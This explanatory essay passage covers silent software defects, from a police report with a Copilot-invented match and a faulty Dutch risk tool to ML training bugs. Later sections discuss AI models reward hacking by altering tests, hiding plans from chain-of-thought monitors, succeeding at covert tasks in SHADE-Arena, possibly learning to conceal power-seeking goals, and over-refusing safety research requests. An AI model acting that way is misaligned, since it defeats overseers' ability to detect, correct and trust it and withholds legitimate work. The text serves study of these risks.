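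People also appear to have made mistakes without Copilot's help. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the invented match to AI. The report claimed that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into the river. In fact, a Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

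Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. The advisory group could have been a further check, but the committee found that the group did not challenge the police enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were public record. The group's members were free to disagree, but they had little independent information because they relied on the police for the facts.

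The force suspended its officers' use of Copilot, and Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported in March that the suspension was still in place. In August, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

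### Why use a score at all?

The training podcast was partly right, though it exaggerated. Probation workers often never learn whether the people they assessed reoffended, so they get little chance to improve their assessments. The services used OxRec partly to make up for this by giving workers information about what had happened to similar people.

Ludwig and Mullainathan collect evidence that unaided judgement in the justice system is poor. In one study they cite, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted the risk of reoffending for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. The correlation between their predictions and what had happened 20 years later was only about 0.2. If half of the defendants had reoffended and the judges had answered "yes" half of the time, a correlation of 0.2 would mean they were right in 60% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

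Judges are also inconsistent, whereas a formula gives the same result for the same answers. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. In Louisiana, judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

This supports using some structured scores, but not all. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that some algorithms were no more accurate than the judges they were meant to help. The studies also concern American judges, and nobody knows how well Dutch probation workers would have done without OxRec. More importantly, the Dutch validation cannot show whether the services' faulty version ranked people better than unaided workers did.

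Ludwig and Mullainathan also argue that well-regulated algorithms are easier to diagnose and repair than human psychology. OxRec partly supports this. Once the Inspectorate examined the code, it could name three specific mistakes, which nobody could do for a worker's gut feeling. But the people who used the tool every day had not found the mistakes in the seven years they had been there.

### Why small errors escape notice

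The West Ham match was easy to disprove because it conflicted with a public record. A probation worker would probably have noticed if OxRec had given a 19-year-old with ten convictions a risk of 2%, but the defects produced believable figures. For a typical person who was not detained, the swap turned a risk of 28% into 35%, and what one person does next cannot show which is right.

Only a large number of outcomes can reveal such an error. Suppose a worker follows up n people who all had a displayed risk of 35% and a true risk of 28%. By chance alone, the observed share will usually fall within about

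1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / n)

of 35% if the displayed risk is right. For this margin to shrink to 7 percentage points, n must be about 180, and even then the worker would have only an even chance of seeing a convincing difference. For the wrong drug parameter, which lowered a detained person's risk from 31% to 29.7%, the same calculation gives about 4,700 people.

The workers also had no earlier, correct version to compare with. The defects were in the software from the first day, so the workers learned what a normal OxRec result looked like from the faulty program, and never saw a sudden jump in the percentages that might have made someone ask why. A colleague's second opinion would not have helped much, because the colleague had learned from the same program.

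The services as a whole were much better placed than any single worker to notice the errors, because they made about 840 assessments a week. Comparing a few weeks' results with convictions two years later could have shown that the percentages were too high for one group and too low for the other. The comparison would not have revealed the cause, since outdated Swedish parameters or a change in Dutch crime could have produced a similar gap. Somebody would still have had to read the code to find it.

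## Why do defects in machine-learning code go unnoticed?

The defects in OxRec remained for seven years even though anyone with the published formula could have checked the results. Programmers who train or run a neural network usually have no formula that gives the right output, so a mistake in their code can be harder to notice. A defect is silent if it makes the output worse or wrong without causing a crash or warning.

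Some defects in ordinary software go unnoticed, but many stop the program or fail a test. A payroll program that needs a missing file stops with an error message, and one that adds up ten salaries wrongly fails a test with a known total. Machine-learning code often lacks both safeguards, and training can hide some of a defect's effects.

### Wrong numbers that fit

Neural networks work on tensors, which are grids of numbers. The software checks that the grids have compatible shapes, meaning the right number of rows, columns and further dimensions, and it usually crashes if they don't. It rarely checks what the numbers mean, so wrong numbers in a grid of the right shape usually don't cause a crash.

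*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) reports an interview with a developer whose program had loaded data with the channels (in a picture, the red, green and blue values) first instead of last. The developer expected this to fail and said, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes another example, in which a programmer converted pixel values between 0 and 1 to whole numbers, turning every value below 1 into 0. The programmer noticed because the image appeared black on the screen. Training programs do not normally display their images, so one with the same defect could feed thousands of black images to a network without anyone seeing them.

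Some mistakes affect only certain inputs. Gao, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems*, describe code that stored a count in a 16-bit number with a maximum of 32,767. The code would have passed a test with short inputs, but it produced invalid values when an input was long enough to exceed that limit. One image program that relied on the code could then produce a black picture.

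### How training hides a mistake

Suppose a company trains a model to predict delivery times from distances. Every delivery takes exactly 2 minutes per kilometre, and the model multiplies the distance d by a single parameter θ. Training should find θ = 2.

Now suppose half of the records give the distance in miles, and the preparation code fails to convert them. A distance of d kilometres then reaches the model as 0.621d. If both halves contain the same mix of distances, training looks for the θ that minimises the average of

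½ (θd − 2d)² + ½ (0.621θd − 2d)²

The minimum is at

θ = 2 × (1 + 0.621) / (1 + 0.621²) = 2.34

For a 20-kilometre trip, which takes 40 minutes, the model predicts 47 minutes if the record is in kilometres and 29 minutes if it is in miles. Yet training seems to have worked, because the average squared error is 95% lower than it was at θ = 0. Correct code would have reduced the error to zero in this example. But real delivery times also depend on traffic and weather, so some error is expected, and the remaining 5% looks like noise.

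If all the records were in miles, training would hide the mistake completely, because the parameter would settle at 3.22 and every prediction would be right. A programmer who later added the missing conversion without retraining the model would make the predictions wrong, and the one for the 20-kilometre trip would jump to 64 minutes. OxRec's parameters came from a published study, so they did not adjust to compensate for the faulty code.

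Training can continue even when the program computes the wrong gradient. The program uses the gradient to work out how to change each parameter to lower the loss. When eight chips share the work, for example, the program should add their gradients and divide by eight. If it divides by eight twice, the resulting gradient is one-eighth of the correct size.

In the delivery example with correct data, suppose each step closes 10% of the gap between θ and 2 in the correct program, but only 1.25% in the defective one. After 100 steps from θ = 0, the correct program has reached 2.00 and the defective one 1.43. The defective program's average squared error has still fallen by 92%, along a smooth curve. After 400 steps, its θ would be within 1% of the correct value, but a company that pays for computing time may stop training long before then.

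A constant factor like this does little harm with Adam, a popular training method that rescales each gradient by its recent size. Mistakes that distort some gradients more than others are more serious, because the network then learns from the wrong mix of corrections.

### Rounding and chance

Two correct programs for the same calculation can give slightly different results. To save time and memory, developers often use bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, with 257 rounded down each time, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A program that splits its work among many chips adds numbers in a different order from a program on one chip, so a small difference between their results does not prove that either program is wrong.

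Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *TTrace* that developers usually compare loss curves and tolerate a gap of a few percentage points, with no firm rule for when a gap is too large. The researchers trained the same model with correct code and with a real defect from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training software. When the faulty code split the model across several chips, it selected the wrong embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. The two loss curves took 4,000 training steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3%.

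Rounding can also make correct code look faulty. In one report that Gao and colleagues examined, the gradients from an optimised program disagreed with a 16-bit reference calculation. The two matched when the developers repeated the reference in 32 bits, so the error was in the 16-bit reference.

### No right answer to compare with

A tester needs a test oracle, a way to determine the correct output. There is usually no independent source for the correct value of any one of the millions of numbers inside a network.

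In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) divide silent bugs into nine categories and conclude that eight have no general oracle, meaning no general way to tell whether an output is correct. A tester can run the same calculation on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip (GPU) and compare the results, but this misses any mistake that both versions share. For most functions, somebody has to work out what the function should return for each input tested.

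A language model's final output is also hard to judge, because the model makes mistakes even when the code is right. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models for their customers. Google's Gemma 3 model was asked for the price of a sandwich order. Under vLLM, it correctly listed $15 of sandwiches, $3 of crisps and $2 of cookies, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. In a trusted reference program, the same model gave the right answer, $29.

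A software defect in how vLLM handled the sliding window lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by nearly 30% without any warning. The sliding window limits how far back in the text parts of the model can look. Anyone who saw only the lower accuracy would probably have blamed the model, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the defect.

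### What studies of bugs have counted

Early studies suggested that most bugs in machine-learning programs are easy to notice. Islam and colleagues found 415 bugs in 2,716 posts about five software libraries on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, and 555 bugs in 500 code changes on GitHub, where developers share and repair code. In the Stack Overflow sample, more than 66% of the bugs caused a crash. About 12% made a program behave wrongly without an error message, and between 8% and 31%, depending on the library, left a model with poor accuracy.

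The GitHub sample differs for two of the libraries. Of the repairs to programs that used Theano, 20% fixed crashes and 59% fixed wrong behaviour that produced no error. For Torch, the shares were 16% and 42%. Islam and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two sources, but a comparison of only five libraries could easily miss one. Crashes may have been so common on Stack Overflow because they produce an error message that a programmer can paste into a question.

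Humbatova and colleagues found more direct evidence that public sources omit some faults. They examined 1,059 posts, reports and code changes, 149 of which concerned faults specific to deep learning, and gathered another 226 examples by interviewing 20 researchers and practitioners. The examples covered 92 types of fault, 27 of which came up only in the interviews. Too little training data, for instance, came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the public sources. (The classification uses "fault" broadly and includes causes of model errors as well as mistakes in code.) They also surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories of fault. For 13 of the categories, at least half the developers had experienced such a fault.

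In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) analysed 308 repaired bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which spread large language models over many chips. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong results and failures to build the software. In one case, the program kept loading the same prompts instead of new ones, without reporting an error. Almost every cause could produce any of the common symptoms, so a symptom gave developers little help in finding the mistake. Of the repairs, 48% changed no more than ten lines.

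Gao and colleagues studied 300 reports about seven libraries that perform a network's basic calculations on GPUs. In 53 of the reports (18%), the calculation finished but gave a wrong result. In one case, the network's output was correct but the gradients were badly wrong. The code skipped parts of the calculation when it computed the output, as intended, but did not record what it had skipped. It then computed the gradients as if it had skipped nothing. A programmer who checked only the output would have found no mistake, but training would have changed the parameters in the wrong way.

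Other researchers looked only for silent defects. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) identified 77 reproducible ones among 1,168 reports about TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Gu and colleagues collected 90 from vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, and studied the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom was lower accuracy on standard tests, at 43.8%. The causes were spread over every layer of the software, and 19.4% came from rounding, with no mistake in the program's logic.

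Jiang and colleagues reproduced 11 known silent defects in Megatron-LM and a companion library. Two scaled the loss incorrectly, which led to wrong gradients, much as in the delivery example. Another kept the parameters from being updated. When the researchers tested the newest versions with many settings, they found three more silent defects, all of which NVIDIA confirmed.

### Why public reports give an incomplete picture

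None of these studies can show how common silent defects are. A silent defect appears in a public report only if somebody notices that the results are poor, suspects the code instead of the model or the data, and reports it. Most researchers then keep only the cases that developers solved. Gao and colleagues replaced any report that contained only symptoms or speculation about the cause. This makes their analysis of causes more reliable, but it removes the defects that were hardest to explain.

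A study's selection rules can greatly affect how many defects it finds. Yu and colleagues required a "bug" label and a linked repair, which left only nine bugs of any kind from Megatron-LM. Jiang and colleagues searched the reports for silent defects without those requirements and found more than nine in Megatron-LM and its companion library alone. Yu and colleagues also point out that many companies train their largest models with private software, whose bugs never appear in public.

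Testing can find defects that nobody has reported. Zhang and colleagues used descriptions of 7,466 past problems to generate new tests for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and found 31 previously unknown silent bugs. Of these, 23 had been in the software for more than three years, and comparing results from an ordinary processor and a GPU would have revealed only one.

These 31 bugs are strong evidence that silent defects can persist in heavily used code, but not all of them were damaging models. Seven produced a wrong message, one made a function slow, and only one produced a wrong gradient. The tests imitated old problems, so they may have missed new kinds of defects.

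### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three software defects in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's engineers had not changed the models' parameters.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
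|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 to 12 September |

The misrouted requests went to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle texts of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). At first, this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed its workload sent more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

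The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

### How the most probable word disappeared

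The compiler fault affected the last step of generating a token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program discards the unlikely ones and picks one of the rest at random. If the user sets the "temperature" to zero, the program should always pick the most probable token.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround for that case and later traced the problem to a mismatch in number precision. The model computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processor natively uses 32-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation then identified different tokens as the most probable.

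In a simplified example with invented numbers, the most likely token has a probability of 0.3754. One part of the program works in 32 bits and records 0.3754 as the highest probability. Another part keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that high, but it uses bf16, which rounds 0.3754 to 0.375. Since 0.375 is less than 0.3754, the program discards the most likely token.

In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding another fault in approximate top-k, the operation the program used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This operation was supposed to be inexact only about the least likely of the tokens it selected, but for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, it returned completely wrong results and could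 drop the most probable token.

Similarly, correcting only OxRec's swapped formulas would have exposed the mistake about short detentions. The fault in Anthropic's system was harder to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The engineers confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where they removed the new code as a precaution. They also switched to an exact version of the operation, which was slightly less efficient.

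If a function in an ordinary program should return the largest item in a list but returns a different one, a simple test would catch the error. When a defect causes a language model to drop its most probable next word, the program picks another, and the sentence may still be fluent. Because the program normally picks words at random, an unusual choice doesn't prove that there is a defect.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

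Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the system, and gave the new version to a small group of users. These checks did not reveal the drop in quality. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong word in the middle of an answer may not change the final result, which is often all a benchmark scores.

The evaluations were also too noisy to reveal the problem. Suppose, using invented accuracy figures, that Claude answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance can move the score by about 2.5 points in either direction. Shrinking that margin to 0.16 points would take about 240,000 questions. At 16% of requests, the drop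 would be 3.2 points, which is just large enough to notice, but the share was that high only in the worst hour.

Such an average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected people. Once the system had sent one of a user's messages to the wrong server, it was likely to send that user's next messages there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misrouted message. Some of them got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

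The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so quality seemed to vary at random. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine workload change. Privacy rules also limited their access to users' conversations, so they often couldn't examine the answers behind the complaints. Anthropic has not published how much worse the affected answers were, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive an evaluation would have had to be to detect the faults.

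Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve its users. It still took a long time to explain another decline in quality in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes each affected different users at different times. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and programmers who used the models directly through its API were unaffected.

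Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, highlighted one of these defects. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic meant to delete Claude's older reasoning text once, but the program deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, which users could easily mistake for a weakness of the model.

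## What can an ordinary defect do to the training of an advanced AI model?

The faults in Claude's servers ended when engineers repaired them, because the models' parameters had never changed. A defect in training code, however, changes the parameters, and its effects remain there after a programmer corrects the code. A defect in the code that computes rewards can even change the model's goals.

After a language model has learned to imitate text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program scores the attempt. This score is the reward. The training program then changes the parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Developers call one attempt an episode. In a simple version of the method, the change after an episode is

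change in θ = η × (r − r̄) × ∇ log π(y | x; θ)

Here π(y | x; θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ responds to task x with output y. The reward is r, the average reward is r̄, and η is a small step size. The gradient, ∇, is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely.

In the delivery-time example, the data contained the right answers, and the defects made the model worse at predicting them. In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the right answers. If a defect divides every reward by eight, the model learns the same behaviour more slowly, but if it multiplies every reward by −1, the model learns the opposite behaviour without slowing down.

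### The sign error of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an accident of this kind at OpenAI. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of four continuations at a time. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a text. They then trained GPT-2 to get high ratings from the reward model.

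Ratings alone would have been a poor guide. In a trial with an automatic rating for cheerfulness, GPT-2 drifted into strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for unnatural text:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

The rating is r, π is the text's probability under the model in training, and ρ is its probability under the original GPT-2. The penalty grows when the model in training assigns high probability to texts that the original would rarely have written, and β sets the penalty's strength.

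While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually produce incoherent text. If the program maximises −R, it maximises −r + β × log(π / ρ), and the penalty for unnatural text becomes a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The researchers do not show the faulty code, but GPT-2 kept writing natural language, so the two flips must have cancelled out for the penalty. The program was then maximising

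−r − β × log(π / ρ)

The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers, using β = 1 and only four possible texts. When the penalty has the right sign, the best strategy gives each text a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β), or to ρ × exp(−r/β) if the rating's sign is flipped.

| Text | Original model | Rating r | Correct code | Only the rating reversed | Rating and penalty reversed |
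|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 20% | +2 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Neutral | 78% | 0 | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| Offensive | 2% | −4 | under 0.1% | 58% | 0% |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 100% |

In the last column, a model that always writes gibberish receives a bonus of log(1/0.0001), or 9.2, while one that always writes the offensive text receives 4 + log(1/0.02), or 7.9. With the penalty intact, gibberish stays rare and the offensive text makes up 58% of the output. Halving β would raise that share to 99%.

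The researchers had told raters to treat sexually explicit or other offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Raters following this sensible instruction gave such content the lowest ratings, so the reversed program rewarded it most. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening of the passage was. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem after the training had finished.

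In the Dutch risk tool, two mistakes cancelled out and gave some people the right result. Here the cancellation made the outcome worse, because gibberish would have been useless but harmless. The program's measure of success would not have revealed the problem, since the reversed reward rises as the text gets more offensive.

### Why developers leave reasoning text ungraded

Newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers search this text for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of another model. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor the company's most advanced model at the time for reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. According to OpenAI's *chain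 of thought monitoring*, the monitored model had found two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments, each of which is a task together with the code that scores it.

Grading the reasoning can destroy this source of information. Suppose a model has to make a program pass some tests. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, but the model can also cheat by altering the tests, which always works. A grader gives 1 point if the program passes and the reasoning doesn't mention cheating, and 0 otherwise.

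| Behaviour | Average reward if the grader ignores the reasoning | Average reward if it reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheating, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

Both graders reward cheating, but the one that reads the model's reasoning also rewards hiding the cheating there. The other grader doesn't reward hiding it, so developers are more likely to see the cheating in the reasoning and fix the environment.

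Reasoning text is an imperfect record even if nobody grades it. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any advanced model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. It makes the narrower claim that Mythos Preview probably cannot think in a long series of steps about a topic it leaves out of its text, because the model needs the text to carry results from one step to the next.

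### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic (2025) stated in a December update to the documentation of Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In its risk report on the next version, Opus 4.6, it wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly give them an incentive to make their reasoning look a particular way.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The new report adds the word "generally" to Anthropic's earlier assurance that it does not train models in such ways.

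This was a software defect in the narrow sense, because the code departed from a stated design. Anthropic has not explained the mistake in more detail. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* offers a guess, which it labels wild speculation. Many groups may have been building environments in parallel, where any group could make the mistake and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

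Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, also points to two earlier cases. For Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The case involving the older Opus 4 seems to have arisen because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid grading the reasoning. That case is harder to call a defect, since there may have been no design for the code to depart from.

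The problem continued in later models. The table gives the share of episodes in which a grader or reward code could see the reasoning.

| Model | Episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same error as Mythos Preview, plus under 0.01% from a separate error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same error as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Far fewer than Opus 4.7 |
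| Claude Mythos 5 | "A small fraction" |

Redwood Research also applies the 8% figure to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's April report gives it only for Mythos Preview. The entries for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from a reader's comment quoting Anthropic's documentation, posted on a forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*. The last entry comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months after the first disclosure. Some of this training may have happened before Anthropic found the error, so the later cases do not prove that a repair failed.

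### Did the exposure change the models?

Reward code that has access to a model's reasoning does not necessarily use it. Another reader objected that rewards for office work or computer use depend on whether the model completed the task. If the code only checks that a spreadsheet contains the right total, the reasoning does not affect the reward, so training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. Others replied that a grading model might well mark down a stated plan to cheat, even if it was mainly meant to check the result.

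Anthropic partly confirms the reply. It says that in some cases the reasoning reached preference models (networks that score outputs as people would), but it does not say how many. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which the reasoning influenced the reward, and the true share could be much lower.

Anthropic does not know how much the defect affected Mythos Preview, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The defect could have contributed, but so could the model's greater general ability. If the earlier models include Opus 4.6, which had the same defect, the defect alone cannot explain the increase.

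Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 allow a better comparison, because the share of exposed episodes fell sharply between them. According to the documentation quoted on the forum, this had no significant effect on hidden-task success or on tests of how informative the reasoning is. But the two models differ in other ways. Anthropic also trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out could persist after the defect is gone.

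### What OpenAI could and could not rule out

OpenAI made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to detect when reasoning text was being graded, scanned its past training, and found that grading models had seen the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among them. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding such mistakes, which shows how little outsiders can learn about training code from a model's behaviour.

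OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It found no easily measurable difference in rewards between graders that received the reasoning and graders that did not. Its measure of how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning and looked for changes in properties such as how confident the text sounded. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and they produced no substantial changes.

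Redwood Research accepted most of this. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the accident had added about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's methods to detect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning may disagree in perhaps 3% of cases because their instructions differ slightly, so OpenAI might not notice if access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

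Redwood Research describes a scenario consistent with all the published results. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. They would make up 0.0015% of all episodes (0.1% of 1.5%). The review's figure is ten times as high because of a multiplication error. If training involved ten trillion tokens in total, as Redwood Research thinks possible, the model would still produce about 150 million tokens in those episodes. It might learn to stop mentioning the goal without giving it up. OpenAI's measure would not change, because the rest of the reasoning would stay the same.

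Nobody has evidence that this happened. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought it unlikely but could not share their reasons, and the reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such statements at about 3%. Even if they had, their reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because they would need to plan it. The main loss would be early warning about the models' goals.

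OpenAI's experiments do not settle the matter, because training may change rare statements about goals faster or slower than it changes a confident tone. The effect also depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. A more direct test would be to check whether alarming statements became rarer in the model's reasoning after the affected training. OpenAI may have run a similar test, but it has not published the result.

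Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. Rewards for the final answer can influence the reasoning, because a model may carry the style of its answers into its reasoning. A model trained on text from older models can also pick up their habits. Either effect could be larger than that of accidental grading in 1.5% of the episodes.

### The argument about process

The two sides disagree little about the harm done so far. Redwood Research is more worried about how long the mistakes went unnoticed. In its post on Anthropic, it argues that companies will have to rely on safety tests to decide whether much more capable models are safe to use. A similar mistake could then ruin a test without anyone knowing. For instance, a model accidentally trained on the safety tests could learn to pass them while behaving badly elsewhere. Redwood Research writes that such mistakes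 "could be fatal" and expects them to become more common as companies leave more of the development to AI.

Anthropic agrees with part of this. It does not think its errors pose significant safety risks for a model like Mythos Preview, but it admits that they reflect a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

The case against Anthropic's processes has limits, some of which Redwood Research acknowledges. Anthropic relied little on reasoning text in its safety argument, so it may have guarded more important parts of its training better. Redwood Research does not consider the incidents typical of the company's safety work. It believes that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but does not think the accidental grading is the main cause. The prediction of fatal errors depends on future models being both able and inclined to do great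 harm, which these incidents cannot establish. The incidents do show that a defect can go unnoticed through the training of several leading models, although a modest sampling audit might have caught it.

### Is a misbehaving model a buggy one?

The 2019 experiments also produced bad behaviour without any known defect. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, again using people's choices as the guide. The resulting models copied 98% of the sentences in their news summaries and 71% of those in their Reddit summaries straight from the source. Yet raters preferred these summaries to ones written by humans in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit.

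The raters' instructions explain much of this. The researchers had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Of 30 news summaries from the copying model, 29 contained only statements supported by the article, compared with 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Some raters may also have checked mainly for copying because it was quick. The code rewarded what the raters preferred, as designed, but the researchers had wanted a different quality.

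A model can also learn the wrong goal from a suitable reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite the well-known example of a computer game that rewarded an AI player for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The player learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both strategies earned the same reward during training, so the scores did not favour the intended one.

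To find the cause, developers can first calculate the reward for a few outputs by hand and compare it with the program's result. This would have exposed the sign error, because a cheerful text would have received a lower reward than an offensive one, contrary to the design. The copied summaries would pass the check, because the raters did prefer them and the program gave them high rewards. To fix that problem, developers would have to change the instructions or the raters' incentives, since there would be no faulty code to correct.

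The coin player's reward is correct in every training level, so developers need to test the player in new situations where the two goals lead to different actions. If they move the coin to the left and the player still runs right, it has learned the wrong goal. More varied levels would then help more than a different reward.

These checks work only if somebody has stated what the reward should be. A model that passes its tests by altering them may be exploiting a defect in the environment, if the designers meant the tests to be read-only. If the designers never considered that a model might alter the tests, the environment has a gap in its specification, like the plate readers in Aurora that may never have been meant to recognise a plate's state.

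The strongest evidence comes from changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When Claude models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts were causing the refusals. It traced this model error to an imbalance between sets of training data and corrected it without training the model on safety research requests.

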